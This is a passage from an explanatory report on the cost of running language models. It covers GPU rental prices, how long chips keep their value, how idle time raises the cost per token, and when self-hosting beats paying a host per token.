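| B200 | $6.75 | $9.07 | $14.21 |
| B300 | – | $10.87 | – |

At the November price, eight B200s rent for $72.56 an hour. If a buyer paid $400,000 for such a server and kept it rented all the time, the income left after electricity, site and maintenance would cover the purchase price in about eight months. This leaves out other costs of renting out servers, such as networks, sales staff and months without a customer. But SemiAnalysis puts the cost of owning a GB300, a close relative of the B300, at $2.31 an hour for a very large company, about a fifth of the B300's rent. Most of the difference is probably due to scarcity, since customers who can't get their own chips will pay a high price to use someone else's.

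The scarcity was easing for some customers by late November. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also owns large AI data centres and rents out part of them. According to SpaceX资讯, SemiAnalysis found that SpaceX had cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200 and B300) from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what big customers such as Anthropic and Google were already paying. Musk replied, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), that groups of up to about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that the two Blackwell chips' rental prices moved in opposite directions that same week. Rent is therefore a good measure of what a chip is worth this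 month, but a poor guide to its value over five years.

Rents provide a check on the example server's 22 cents. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (September 2026) divides rents by measured output for two open-weight models and gets between 12 and 35 cents per million output tokens on fully used chips. The H100 figure is about 27 cents. At a rent of $3.28 an hour, that implies about 3,400 tokens per second per chip, or 27,000 for a machine with eight. The example server's 20,000 is in the same range, though a larger model or a faster service would lower it considerably.

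### How long a chip keeps its value

The five-year life is the most disputed input, because the profits of some of the world's largest companies depend on a similar assumption. In its accounts, a company spreads the price of a machine over its expected life, which is called depreciation. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip. Depreciating it over eight years instead of four cuts the annual expense from $10,000 to $5,000, which raises reported profit even though the business itself hasn't changed.

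Cloud companies have been lengthening the useful lives they assume for their servers. SiliconANGLE reports that Amazon went from three years to four in January 2020, after finding that it could earn money from its servers for longer. Others followed, and the three largest cloud companies came to assume six years. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the lenders of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, also agreed to six years, with equal depreciation charges and no value left at the end.

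Michael Burry, an investor famous for predicting the 2008 housing crash, thinks these lives are too long. According to Fortune (2025), he called the practice "one of the most common frauds in the modern era" and estimated that big technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He argues that Nvidia releases better chips so often that older ones lose their value within a few years. Resale prices give his argument some support. Neural Foundry, a newsletter that disagrees with Burry, concedes that the V100, a 2017 chip that once cost about $10,000, now sells for a few hundred dollars.

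Chips rarely wear out. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, notes that Google's cloud kept its P100 chips until nine years after their launch and Microsoft's kept its V100s until eight years after theirs, and that neither company retired them because they had stopped working. People often quote a failure rate of 9% a year for the H100, but Zeoli traces it to a count of interruptions during a Meta training run, and most chip memory errors need only a restart. At a US research centre, technicians replaced 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s per year. Those rates are based on only six replaced cards, but even rates several times higher would hardly affect a five-year life.

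Burry's argument is about what an old chip can earn, so the better evidence is rent. In 2026 that evidence mostly went against him:

- The H100, then four years old, rented for 22% more in early September than a month earlier, according to 정.
- Rents for the A100, which dates from 2020, rose 20% between March and September. Ornn also found that customers were renting 90% of the A100s on offer, up from 74%, even though the number on offer had grown.
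- CoreWeave has rented out A100s under contracts that run into 2029. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* attributes the demand to power shortages and to existing buildings.

Ornn even finds a case where the older chip costs less per token. On gpt-oss-120b, which uses only 5.1 billion of its parameters for each token, a million output tokens cost 12 cents on a rented A100 and 27 cents on a rented H100. But the two measurements come from different software setups, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

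Ornn's estimates for long contracts are more mixed. An A100 on a five-year contract rents for 80% of its one-month price, an H100 for 60% and an H200 for 44%. The market apparently expects the newer chips to lose much of their earning power, since their rents have further to fall. These prices are analysts' estimates rather than offers anyone can accept.

A shortage can also make an old chip look more durable than it is. In November, Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. SpaceX began offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the current market price, SpaceX资讯 reports. That is still more than an H200 cost in early September, so the drop reversed only part of the autumn's rise. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects more chips to become available in the United States as new rules cut Chinese companies off from them.

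Rajgopal thinks this kind of evidence isn't enough to prove either side right, because they are measuring different things. What a company paid for a chip, what the chip earns inside the business, what a buyer would pay for it today, and what the same computing power would now cost can all differ. A chip can earn good money in its sixth year and still have been a bad investment. It can also run perfectly while a rival's new machine does the same work for a third of the cost.

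The rival's machine is the greater threat to anyone who sells tokens, because the annuity formula charges the same amount every year, which works only if customers will pay as much for the server's tokens in year five as in year one. Zeoli argues that a chip earns most of its money early and that no large cloud company's depreciation reflects this. Suppose the amount the owner of the example server can recover towards its purchase price falls by 30% a year. To get back the $400,000 with 10% interest, the owner must recover $178,643 in the first year, because only $42,892 can be recovered in the fifth. With running costs included, the owner needs 34 cents per million tokens in the first year and 12 cents in the fifth, instead of 22 cents throughout. An owner who charges only 22 cents in the first year will therefore lose money, however long the chips last.

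The disputed hardware lifetimes put the cost of a token in a fairly narrow range. At a 10% cost of capital, a million tokens cost 31 cents if the hardware lasts three years and 20 cents if it lasts six. A company that assumes the wrong lifetime may report profits it doesn't have, but the full cost is far above the 1.3 cents of electricity in either case.

### Does paid-off hardware make tokens nearly free?

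After five years, the owner of the example server has recovered the $400,000 with interest, and the machine probably still works. A million tokens now costs 1.3 cents in electricity, or 5.5 cents with site and maintenance, so it seems the owner can use or sell tokens for next to nothing. The same seems true even of a machine that arrived yesterday, since the owner has spent the money whether or not the machine runs. Economists call this a sunk cost, and it should not influence later decisions.

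The argument is right for an idle machine. If the server would otherwise sit unused at night, the owner can have it write 100 million tokens of notes on old contracts for $1.33 of electricity. An owner who went by the full cost of $22 might turn down the job even though it was worth $10. The extra cost may even be below $1.33, since a server uses some power when idle.

The argument fails if someone else would pay to use the machine. Musk has told SpaceX engineers that wasting chips is a firing offence, because Anthropic and Google pay billions to rent the same capacity, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). Anthropic alone agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, according to the share prospectus that Willison (2026) quotes. For every hour that SpaceX uses a chip it could rent out, it gives up the rent, whatever it paid for the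 chip.

The same applies to the example server. If its chips rent for as much as H100s did in October, $2.74 an hour, the owner gives up $21.92 an hour by not renting out the machine. That is 30 cents per million tokens, more than the 22 cents they cost while the owner was still paying for the hardware. If the owner could rent it out only 80% of the time, the figure would still be 24 cents. Old hardware provides cheap tokens only once its rent has fallen, which for the A100 had not happened by the autumn of 2026.

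The owner can sometimes sell the machine instead. But Cape Fear Advisors point out that the credit agreements of CoreWeave and two similar companies forbid them to sell their servers in the ordinary course of business. These companies can still rent an old machine out again, and the lowest rent they would accept depends on how little they gain by leaving it switched off.

An owner who wants to stay in business also has to save for a replacement machine. To have $400,000 in five years, with savings that earn 10%, the owner must put aside $65,519 a year. That adds 10 cents per million tokens to the 5.5 cents of running costs. If the next machine costs half as much for the same output, it adds only 5 cents. Someone who charges only for electricity can keep running until the server breaks down, but then can't afford another. A hobbyist may not mind, but a company whose customers expect the service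 to continue can't price its tokens this way.

Finally, the argument fails when the machine is full, as it does for passenger 51 on the coach. If all 20,000 tokens per second are in use, another customer's request has to wait, push out someone else's, or go to a second server. In the first two cases, the cost is the value of the delayed or lost work. In the third, the owner pays another $400,000 and needs to earn at least 22 cents per million tokens to recover it. A provider with growing demand is usually in this position, so it keeps buying hardware no matter how many of its old servers are paid off.

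### A published near-zero cost

Some published figures for local hardware make the argument look stronger than it is. *Humains-Junior* (Yaron, Bystritsky and Yaron, 2025) presents a model with 3.8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single chip. The paper reports that the model answers questions about documents roughly as accurately as GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model. It lists the cost per million tokens as $0.33 from a cloud provider and "≈$0" on the user's own hardware.

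Their calculation starts with a $10,000 chip that lasts two years, which comes to $0.57 an hour with no cost of capital. Electricity adds $0.15, for a total of $0.72 an hour. They assume "the same throughput" as on a rented chip, about 45 tokens per second, and arrive at roughly $0.00016 per thousand tokens, or 16 cents per million.

With those inputs, a million tokens cost $4.44, which is 28 times the published figure and 13 times the cloud price. The chip produces 162,000 tokens an hour at 45 tokens per second, and each hour costs $0.72. To bring the cost down to 16 cents, the chip would have to produce 1,250 tokens per second. The published figure may treat the cost per second as the cost per thousand tokens. At $0.57 an hour, a second costs $0.00016, but the chip takes 22 seconds to produce a thousand tokens.

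Such slips are easy to make with numbers this small. In Red Hat's guide, a company that spends $50,000 a month on 50 billion tokens pays $1 per million. Red Hat then writes that cutting the bill to $40,000 would lower the price to about 8 cents per million, but the correct figure is 80 cents.

Even if the chip is treated as already paid for, the cost isn't near zero. Electricity alone costs 93 cents per million tokens, nearly three times the cloud provider's full price. That is also about 70 times the example server's electricity cost, because the Humains-Junior chip answers one request at a time. Yaron and colleagues estimate that handling 8 to 16 requests together would cut the cost on a rented chip from $22.60 per million tokens to about $2. The same proportional reduction on the user's own chip would cut the cost from $4.44 to 39 cents, still slightly above the cloud price.

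Local hardware can produce tokens for much less than this if it has enough work. Jungo and An translated about 18,100 sentences with a model of similar size, 4 billion parameters. In one test it wrote 8.08 million tokens, including its reasoning, for an estimated 24 cents, or 3 cents per million tokens. At $0.79 an hour, 24 cents pays for about 18 minutes, so the model produced about 7,400 tokens per second. The hourly rate is close to the $0.72 in the Humains-Junior calculation, so nearly all of the difference between 3 cents and $4.44 comes from how many tokens the chip produced per hour.

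## Correcting for idle time

The example server makes tokens for 22 cents per million only if it runs at full load day and night. It costs $16.01 an hour however few requests arrive, so in a quiet hour each token has to carry more of that cost. If U is the utilisation, the server produces 72 × U million tokens in an hour, and

full cost per million tokens = $16.01 / (72 × U) = $0.222 / U

The rule works for any machine: divide the cost at full load by the utilisation.

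| Utilisation | Output tokens per second | Full cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20,000 | $0.22 |
| 60% | 12,000 | $0.37 |
| 30% | 6,000 | $0.74 |
| 10% | 2,000 | $2.22 |
| 1% | 200 | $22.24 |

The formula slightly overstates the cost, because a server uses less electricity when idle. Even if an idle server used no electricity, tokens would still cost $2.10 per million at one-tenth load.

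Real chips do draw power while they wait. Vadari (2026), in *The Model Parking Tax*, measured 72 watts for an H100 with nothing loaded and 122 watts for one with a program loaded but no work to do. The extra 50 watts come from the chip keeping its clock at full speed, so they don't depend on the size of the model, and a driver setting removes nearly all of them. On eight chips, that setting would save the owner of the example server about 3 cents an hour, compared with the $12.05 an hour that the idle hardware costs.

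### From request rates to batch sizes

An owner usually knows how many requests arrive, but the cost of a token depends on how many the machine processes together. Little's law, a theorem from the mathematics of queues, connects the two:

N = λ × W

Here λ is the average number of requests arriving per second, W is the average time each request spends in the machine, and N is the average number in the machine at once. If two customers a minute enter a shop and each stays ten minutes, the shop holds 20 customers on average. The law holds for any pattern of arrivals, as long as the long-run averages are stable.

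Suppose the example server takes eight seconds to write a 400-token answer. At full load it finishes 50 answers a second, so its batch is 50 × 8, or 400 requests. If only five requests arrive per second, the batch is at most 40. It will probably be smaller, because a server with fewer requests in its batch often writes faster and finishes each one sooner.

Few organisations generate close to 50 requests a second. A company whose 1,000 employees each ask 20 questions a day needs 8 million output tokens a day, which the server could produce in under seven minutes at full load. Spread over an eight-hour day, the questions arrive at 0.7 per second, and the server processes them in batches of five or six. The server costs $384 a day, so the company pays $48 per million tokens.

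### Patil's experiment

Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, surveyed more than 15 public cost calculators and found that over 90% took only a model's name and a token count as input. Others let the user enter a utilisation. Patil objected that utilisation results from traffic, so users can't choose it. He therefore set out to measure how cost changes with the request rate.

The experiment used a Microsoft cloud server with two H100s, at a list price of $6.98 an hour per chip. Patil tested three open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, which uses all its parameters for every token; Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 3 billion of its 30 billion; and Mixtral 8x7B, which uses 13 billion of its 47 billion and needed both chips. Each ran at 16 bits and at 8 bits, with requests arriving at random at average rates of 1, 5, 10, 25, 50, 100 and 200 per second. That makes 42 runs, each with 500 measured requests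 of 512 input tokens and 256 output tokens. These are the results for Llama at 16 bits:

| Requests per second | Median wait for first token | Utilisation | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 s | 4% | $7.60 |
| 5 | 0.04 s | 20% | $1.54 |
| 10 | 0.05 s | 40% | $0.79 |
| 25 | 0.11 s | 85% | $0.37 |
| 50 | 0.42 s | 98% | $0.32 |
| 100 | 2.6 s | 100% | $0.31 |
| 200 | 3.7 s | 100% | $0.31 |

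By Little's law, Patil's timings imply that the chip held fewer than two requests at a time at the lowest request rate, about 30 at 10 requests per second, and perhaps 240 at 25 requests per second.

Across all runs, the cost ranged from $0.21 per million output tokens, for Qwen at 8 bits and full load, to $15.25, for Mixtral at 16 bits and one request per second. That 73-fold range overstates the effect of idle time, because the two figures come from different models and Mixtral used twice as many chips. For each model at a given precision, the cost fell by a factor of 17.5 to 36.3 as traffic rose.

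At one request per second, a chip writing 256-token answers produces 0.92 million tokens an hour. At $6.98 an hour, those tokens cost about $7.60 per million, whatever the model. As expected, Llama and Qwen cost the same at that rate in the experiment, and using 8-bit numbers didn't lower the cost. The cost fell quickly with more traffic, and at ten requests a second Llama was already within a factor of 2.5 of its lowest cost. But even one request a second, which Patil calls near idle, is 86,400 a day, more than four times what the company with 1,000 employees sends.

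Full load also makes users wait. Patil set a sample standard for an interactive service, requiring 99% of requests to get their first token within 0.3 seconds and each later token within 50 milliseconds. Under that standard, the chip could accept only 25 Llama requests per second, which raised the cost from 31 to 37 cents per million tokens. Across the six combinations of model and precision, meeting the standard raised the cost by between 13% and 91%.

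Patil then repeated the test on A100s, which rented for $3.67 an hour, and found that the cost fell by a factor of 7 to 11.4 as traffic rose. This range is narrower because the A100 has a lower peak output. Patil attributes it partly to the lower rent, but rent can't affect the ratio because it changes the cost by the same proportion at low and high load. For Llama at 16 bits, the A100 cost nearly the same as the H100 at full load (35 cents against 31), but only about half as much at one request per second (about $4.00 against $7.60). An owner with little traffic is therefore better off buying a cheap chip than a fast one.

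The dollar figures are based on limited tests. Patil worked alone, using small models and random text instead of real prompts. The figures also use on-demand list prices, which can be two or three times what a customer pays under a long reservation. The single-chip costs assume that another customer pays for the server's second H100; if no one does, the $7.60 figure doubles to $15.20.

The pattern looks more reliable. The range widened when Patil varied the length of the requests, and burstier arrivals changed the cost by less than 1% in the one configuration tested. Different serving software cut Llama's range from 24-fold to 12-fold because that software's peak output was lower.

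An earlier study of medical requests found a smaller effect. Zhuang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, ran their model WiNGPT-3.5 on two A800s, the version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China. The model answered 2,993 requests in 2,034 seconds handling eight at a time and in 774 seconds handling 48, so the cost of the test fell 2.6-fold, from 89 cents to 34. The model happened to write fewer tokens in the faster run, so the cost per output token fell less, about 2.2-fold, from 96 cents per million to 43.

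The effect is smaller mainly because the test began with eight requests at a time, which already share each read of the parameters. In Zhuang and colleagues' data, the cost per token kept falling past 48 requests, to about 37 cents at 64. They recommend 48 as the best setting and report that throughput drops sharply beyond it, but the drop was in the speed each user got, which fell from 21 tokens per second to under 19 and missed their target of 20.

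### Why a busy chip can be nearly empty

Nvidia's standard monitoring tool displays GPU utilisation, the percentage of time the chip is running any program, however little of the chip's capacity that program uses. Patil notes that this percentage can be high even at one request per second, when the chip is producing 4% of the tokens it could.

More detailed tools can also mislead. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) examines a counter that engineers often use to judge how busy an H100 is. At 16 bits, the chip multiplies matrices in blocks of 64 rows, and during decode each request fills one row. With a batch of eight, 56 of the 64 rows hold nothing useful, but the counter includes the chip's work on them. It therefore overstates the useful arithmetic by a factor of 64 at a batch of one and 8 at a batch of eight. For one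 model at a batch of 32, it showed about 72% while half of every block was empty. Retuning the software can't fill the empty rows, so the owner needs more requests.

However, low measured use doesn't prove that a chip has spare capacity. In *ROSE* (2026), a replay of 24 hours of real traffic on eight Nvidia chips used 18.9% of their computing capacity on average, but even the well-run server in Erdil's model used only 15% of its rated arithmetic.

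A better method is to count tokens. Red Hat recommends adding simulated users until the system slows down, to find its practical maximum output, and then comparing that with the number of tokens it actually produces. In one of its examples, a system could process 1,440 million tokens a day but processes 500 million, a utilisation of 35%. If engineers tune the system to handle 1,800 million, utilisation falls to 28%, but the cost per token stays the same because the bill and the number of tokens haven't changed. The tuning saves money only if the owner finds more work for the system or gives up some of the hardware.

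### How busy company machines are

Most published measurements come from studies of idle machines, so they lean towards cases of low utilisation. Vadari monitored 14 H100s in production use for 18 days, and the monitoring tool reported an average utilisation of 0.11%. Half of the GPUs had no program loaded. If true utilisation were 0.11%, the example server's tokens would cost $202 per million.

A larger study, *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026), tracked about 1,000 model services at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The services were chosen because they had few requests, and together they held about 4,000 Nvidia H20 chips. About 3,000 of those chips received no real requests during the two weeks studied. Ant kept them ready in case it needed to return to an older version or run later tests. The study also measured 1,100 chips that did receive requests. It counted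 a service as idle once a minute had passed without a request, and by that measure the chips were idle 47.8% of the time. Their utilisation must have been well below the remaining 52.2%, since a service with a single request counted as busy.

*The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Vadari, 2026) reports that in an academic cluster of 756 chips, programs that served models were idle for 61% of the time they were running. A university's mix of work may differ a lot from a company's.

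Even popular services have idle time, because their owners must buy enough chips for the busiest hour. *MOLT* (2026) compares the peak with the average over a week in three public records of traffic. The peak was 4.1 times the average in BurstGPT, 3.0 times in a Microsoft coding service and 1.7 times in a Microsoft chat service. An owner who bought exactly enough chips for the peak would average 24%, 33% or 59% utilisation. On the example server, a million tokens would then cost 91, 67 or 38 cents.

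Cloud software can add and remove chips as traffic changes, but a new copy of a model takes minutes to start, so operators keep spare capacity. One platform aims for 60% utilization by default.

### How large providers fill the gaps

A provider with many customers needs less spare capacity for each of them, because one customer's busy minute often coincides with another's quiet one. Suppose each of n customers needs μ tokens per second on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much demand varies) of σ. If the customers act independently, their total demand averages nμ, but its standard deviation is only σ√n. A provider that keeps capacity for three standard deviations above the average then has

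utilisation = nμ / (nμ + 3σ√n) = 1 / (1 + 3σ/(μ√n))

If σ is twice μ, a single customer with its own machines uses 14% of their capacity on average. A hundred customers who share machines use 63%, and 10,000 use 94%. On hardware like the example server, the cost per million tokens would fall from $1.56 for the single customer to $0.36 for a hundred and $0.24 for 10,000.

People in the same country tend to work at the same hours, so real customers' demand isn't independent. Pooling customers removes the random variation but leaves the daily cycle, which is probably why traffic at Microsoft's large services still peaks so far above its average. Customers in other time zones help to flatten the cycle.

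Providers can also have several models share the same chips. Alibaba Cloud's Aegaeon system lets one chip switch between models from token to token. In a test lasting several months, it cut the number of Nvidia H20 chips that a group of models needed from 1,192 to 213, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba Cloud says it cut Nvidia AI GPU use by 82%*. If the total workload stayed the same, each chip did 5.6 times as much work. Alibaba Cloud has since put the core technology into its commercial service.

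Providers fill the remaining idle hours by selling them at a discount to customers who can wait. The hosting company Doubleword charges $3.96 per million output tokens for an immediate answer from DeepSeek V4 Pro, $2.97 for a delayed one and $1.98 for batch work, according to its page *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*.

Charging half price for batch jobs can make sense even when that price is below full cost. Suppose customers who want immediate answers keep the example server 40% busy. To cover its costs, the owner must charge them 56 cents per million tokens. If batch jobs at half price fill another 40%, the owner breaks even by charging 37 cents for immediate answers and 18.5 cents for batch work. Both groups pay less than 56 cents, and the batch customers pay less than the 22 cents that a million tokens cost at full load. No investor is subsidising them, because batch work that fits on the existing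 server adds only electricity costs.

DeepSeek varies its prices by time of day. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek slashes off-peak prices to balance out AI demand* (2025) reports that in February 2025 the company cut prices by 50% to 75% between 12:30 and 8:30 a.m. Beijing time to reduce spikes in demand. When it released the finished version of V4 Pro in August 2026, DeepSeek (2026) set off-peak rates at half the peak rates. Peak hours run from 9 a.m. to noon and from 2 to 6 p.m., according to TechNode's *DeepSeek to introduce peak and off-peak pricing for its API* (2026), and The Standard reports that weekends soon became off-peak as well. This leaves 35 of the week's 168 hours at the higher rate. DeepSeek had raised its prices sharply beforehand, according to The Standard, so the scheme is partly a surcharge for busy hours.

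A company that develops its own models can use quiet hours for research. In reinforcement learning, a training method, the model attempts many tasks and learns from the results. Most of this work is ordinary inference with no customer waiting, so it suits chips that customers aren't using.

Lent chips are hard to return in time. Shi and colleagues found that most idle periods on Ant's chips were short, with a median of 62 seconds, although 59% of the idle time fell in periods longer than an hour. A model takes about four minutes to start from disk, which would let Ant lend out less than 8% of its chip time while still meeting its commitments to customers. Their system keeps an idle model in the server's main memory, so that even a large one can restart in about four seconds. In a simulation based on a week of real traffic, this raised the share to 38%, or 417 of the 1,100 chips. They describe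 that as an upper limit because it assumes an endless supply of research work and ignores the problem of fitting jobs onto particular servers. They had tested actual lending on only one machine.

### What a small owner can do

The company with 1,000 employees can pool its own demand, though it can't attract thousands of outside customers. Red Hat suggests moving every team's AI work onto one shared cluster, running batch jobs at night and choosing hardware to suit the traffic. For a little-used internal chatbot, for example, it suggests replacing eight H100s with eight cheaper L40S chips. A company that rents by the hour can also switch the machines off when it doesn't need them, which cuts the bill by 73% if it uses them for 45 hours a week. A company that owns its machines saves only the electricity by doing this.

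Night work lowers the average cost the most. If the company has the example server write 400 million tokens of notes on its archives each night, the job takes about five and a half hours and the average cost per million tokens falls from $48 to 94 cents. The company still pays about $384 a day, so it gets the notes cheaply but saves nothing on answering its employees' questions.

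## Comparing self-hosting with paying per token

Once a buyer can estimate how busy a machine will be, the remaining question is whether someone else sells the same tokens for less.

### The procedure

The buyer starts by measuring a month of use, counting new input, repeated input and output separately and noting the busiest hour. A trial project is a poor guide to these figures. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells both rented chips and tokens. Its *LLM Inference Hosting Decision Tool* warns that real use is often 10 to 20 times the prototype's, and that a 200-token question can trigger 2,000 to 20,000 tokens of reasoning.

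Next, the buyer tests open-weight models on its own tasks and picks the cheapest one that does them well enough. If only a closed model passes, self-hosting isn't an option, because the buyer can't download the model.

The buyer then looks up what other companies charge to run the same model. Most published comparisons instead compare the cost of running an open-weight model on the buyer's machine with the API price of a closed model. This confuses the choice of model with the choice of who runs it, even though a buyer can switch to a cheaper model without owning any hardware. OpenRouter passes requests on to many hosts, and its page *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* lists 23 providers for this open-weight model. Most charge 10 to 30 cents per million input tokens and 48 cents to $1.20 per million output tokens.

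To the cost of the machine, the buyer adds what an API price already includes: staff, spare capacity for breakdowns and busy hours, and the work of testing and installing new models. The last step is to solve for the break-even volume:

V* = F / p

F is the monthly cost of self-hosting and p is the API price per million tokens, so V* is in millions of tokens per month. F includes electricity, on the assumption that the machine runs all the time.

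### Break-even on the example server

If the example server needs $100,000 a year of staff time, its cost rises from $16.01 an hour to $27.42, or about $20,000 a month. At full capacity, it produces 52.6 billion tokens a month.

| API price per million tokens | Break-even volume per month | Utilisation needed |
|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 2 billion | 4% |
| $2.00 | 10 billion | 19% |
| $1.00 | 20 billion | 38% |
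| $0.50 | 40 billion | 76% |
| $0.38 | 52.6 billion | 100% |

If the API charges less than 38 cents, self-hosting costs more however busy the server is. Even a price of 50 cents is hard to beat, because demand is likely to fall well short of the server's capacity. AWS's tool assumes by default that demand will reach 65% of capacity, and the traffic records in the previous section averaged between 24% and 59% of their peaks.

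The company with 1,000 employees uses about 170 million tokens in a month of working days. At $2 per million, it would pay a host about $340, so it has no reason to spend $20,000 on a server and someone to look after it.

A second server, kept in reserve for breakdowns, would raise the monthly cost to about $31,700. The break-even volume would rise to 16 billion tokens a month against a price of $2 per million tokens, and to 63 billion against $0.50, which is more than the first server can produce. A cheaper backup would be an account with a host that runs the same open-weight model, if the company is allowed to send its data there.

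The table simplifies by using one blended price for all tokens. Hosts charge separately for input, cache reads and output, and the server's 20,000 output tokens per second would fall if it also had to process long documents. Before deciding, a buyer should price a month's input, cache reads and output at the host's separate rates, then compare that bill with the cost of enough machines to do the same work.

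### What cache reads do to the comparison

The difference is largest for coding agents. Woolf reports that cache reads make up 96% to 99% of their token spending. A detailed bill suggests that this range is right for the number of tokens but somewhat high for the money. Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, recorded one developer's use of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 over 28 days:

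| | Million tokens | Price per million | Cost | Share of bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input, not stored | 1 | $5.00 | $5 | 0.1% |
| New input, stored in the cache | 108 | $6.25 | $675 | 7.7% |
| Cache reads | 15,202 | $0.50 | $7,601 | 86.5% |
| Output | 20 | $25.00 | $504 | 5.7% |
| Total | 15,331 | $0.57 on average | $8,785 | 100% |

Putting the $25 output price into the break-even formula would overstate the average price of these tokens by a factor of 44. For this developer, the price of cache reads matters far more than the price of output. With Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic cut the output price by a fifth, to $20, and the cache-read price by 60%, from 50 cents to 20 cents. If the developer used the same number of tokens with the new model and Anthropic kept the same surcharge for storing input, the bill would fall to about $4,000.

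Cheap cache reads also make it hard for self-hosting to cost less than paying a host of an open-weight model. Some hosts of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash charge 15 cents per million tokens for input, 0.3 cents for cache reads and 60 cents for output. At those rates, the developer's 15 billion tokens would cost $74. The example server and its staff cost about $18,400 over the same 28 days, so self-hosting would break even at about 250 such developers.

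These developers would use only a tenth of the server's output capacity of 20,000 tokens per second, but they would also send it nearly 1.6 million input tokens per second, mostly repeated. In the agent benchmark described earlier, each GB300 chip processed about 80,000 tokens per second, counting cache reads. Eight chips at that speed could serve about 100 of these developers, whose combined API bill would be $7,500. Self-hosting would cost about two and a half times as much as paying a host, even at full capacity. This is a rough estimate, because the benchmark ran a different DeepSeek model on shorter conversations.

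Self-hosted cache reads carry no per-token charge, but they save work only while the stored results are still in memory. When Peng and colleagues ran an open-weight model on their own cluster for a second 28-day period, 86.4% of the input came from the cache, compared with 99.3% on Claude. Their cluster therefore had to process about 14% of its input afresh, compared with less than 1% for Anthropic's servers. The agent software differed between the two periods, which may explain part of the gap.

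Hosts also differ in how much of the input they find in their caches, so list prices can be misleading. OpenRouter publishes the average price customers pay. One host of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lists input at 12 cents, but its customers pay an average of 1.1 cents because 93% of their input is cached. Another lists input at 30 cents and finds only 75% of it in the cache, so its customers pay an average of nearly 10 cents.

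### Why break-even studies disagree

Published estimates of the volume at which self-hosting becomes cheaper than paying per token range from about 50 million to 15 billion tokens a month. The studies differ mainly in how busy they assume the machine is and which API they compare it with.

The 50 million figure comes from *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025), which compared nine open-weight models with closed ones such as GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus. It calculated how many months the chips would take to pay for themselves by dividing their price by the monthly API bill saved, less electricity. For small models running on a $2,000 Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming chip, this took 0.3 to 3 months. The largest models needed $60,000 to $240,000 of chips, which took between 4 months and almost 6 years to pay for themselves.

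These periods assume the chips generate tokens at full speed throughout office hours. They leave out staff, the cost of capital and the computer that holds the chips. Pan and colleagues also assume two thirds of all tokens are output, which overstates the API bill for anyone who mainly uses the model to read documents.

The full-load assumption matters most for the small firms to which they recommend the RTX 5090. They describe these firms as using less than 10 million tokens a month, but the break-even periods assume 95 to 127 million. If a firm runs their 32-billion-parameter model instead of paying for GPT-5, the chip pays for itself in 2.3 months at full load, but takes 29 months at 10 million tokens a month. The right comparison is with a hosted model of similar quality. Doubleword's *Models & Pricing* lists Qwen3.8 27B, a newer open-weight model of about the same size, at 45 cents for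 input and $3 for output. Against that price, the chip takes eight years to pay for itself.

Patil criticised Pan and colleagues for assuming full load and used measured traffic to recalculate the point at which self-hosting becomes cheaper. At full load, the Mixtral model on two H100s looked far cheaper than any of the closed APIs in the comparison. At one request per second it cost slightly more than Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it needed 1.5 to 2 requests per second to cost less than the cheaper APIs. For Llama 3.1 8B, Patil puts the crossover below one request per second, provided another customer pays for the server's second chip. Patil adds that API discounts for caching, batch work and large contracts would raise these thresholds.

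The break-even volume is much higher if the alternative is a hosted small model. OpenRouter's *Qwen3 8B* lists an open-weight model the same size as Llama 3.1 8B at 5 cents per million input tokens and 40 cents per million output tokens. Patil's test requests had two input tokens for every output token, so the hosted model would cost 50 cents per million output tokens, input included. To match that, Patil's $6.98-an-hour chip would have to answer about 15 requests per second, or 1.3 million a day, not counting staff costs.

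The 15 billion figure comes from Olympio, Servera Bondroit and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking*. They rented one A100 for $3.07 an hour and found a break-even volume of 3.7 billion tokens a month against an API price of 60 cents per million tokens, or 14.9 billion against 15 cents. They put the chip's capacity at 288 million tokens a month at 70% utilisation and concluded that a single chip can't break even.

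That capacity looks far too low. It implies a top speed of 157 tokens per second, but in the paper's tests the chip served 200 users at once, at 21 to 27 tokens per second each. That is 4,100 to 5,300 tokens per second in total, or roughly 8 to 10 billion a month at 70% utilisation. With enough work, one chip could therefore undercut an API price of 60 cents, but not one of 15 cents.

Peng and colleagues measured the cost of a developer's real work. In the second period, the developer switched from Claude to GLM-5.1 and then GLM-5.2, open-weight models from the Chinese company Zhipu, running on four Nvidia B200-class chips. The costs included computing, running costs and the time the developer spent repairing faulty code. They totaled $9,774 with Claude. With GLM, they totaled $14,051 if the developer paid for the chips around the clock, and $5,859 if the developer paid for 160 hours and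 colleagues paid for the rest. The 160 hours is an accounting convention, because the agents also ran outside office hours. Peng and colleagues estimate that GLM is cheaper only if the developer pays for less than about 405 of the period's 672 hours.

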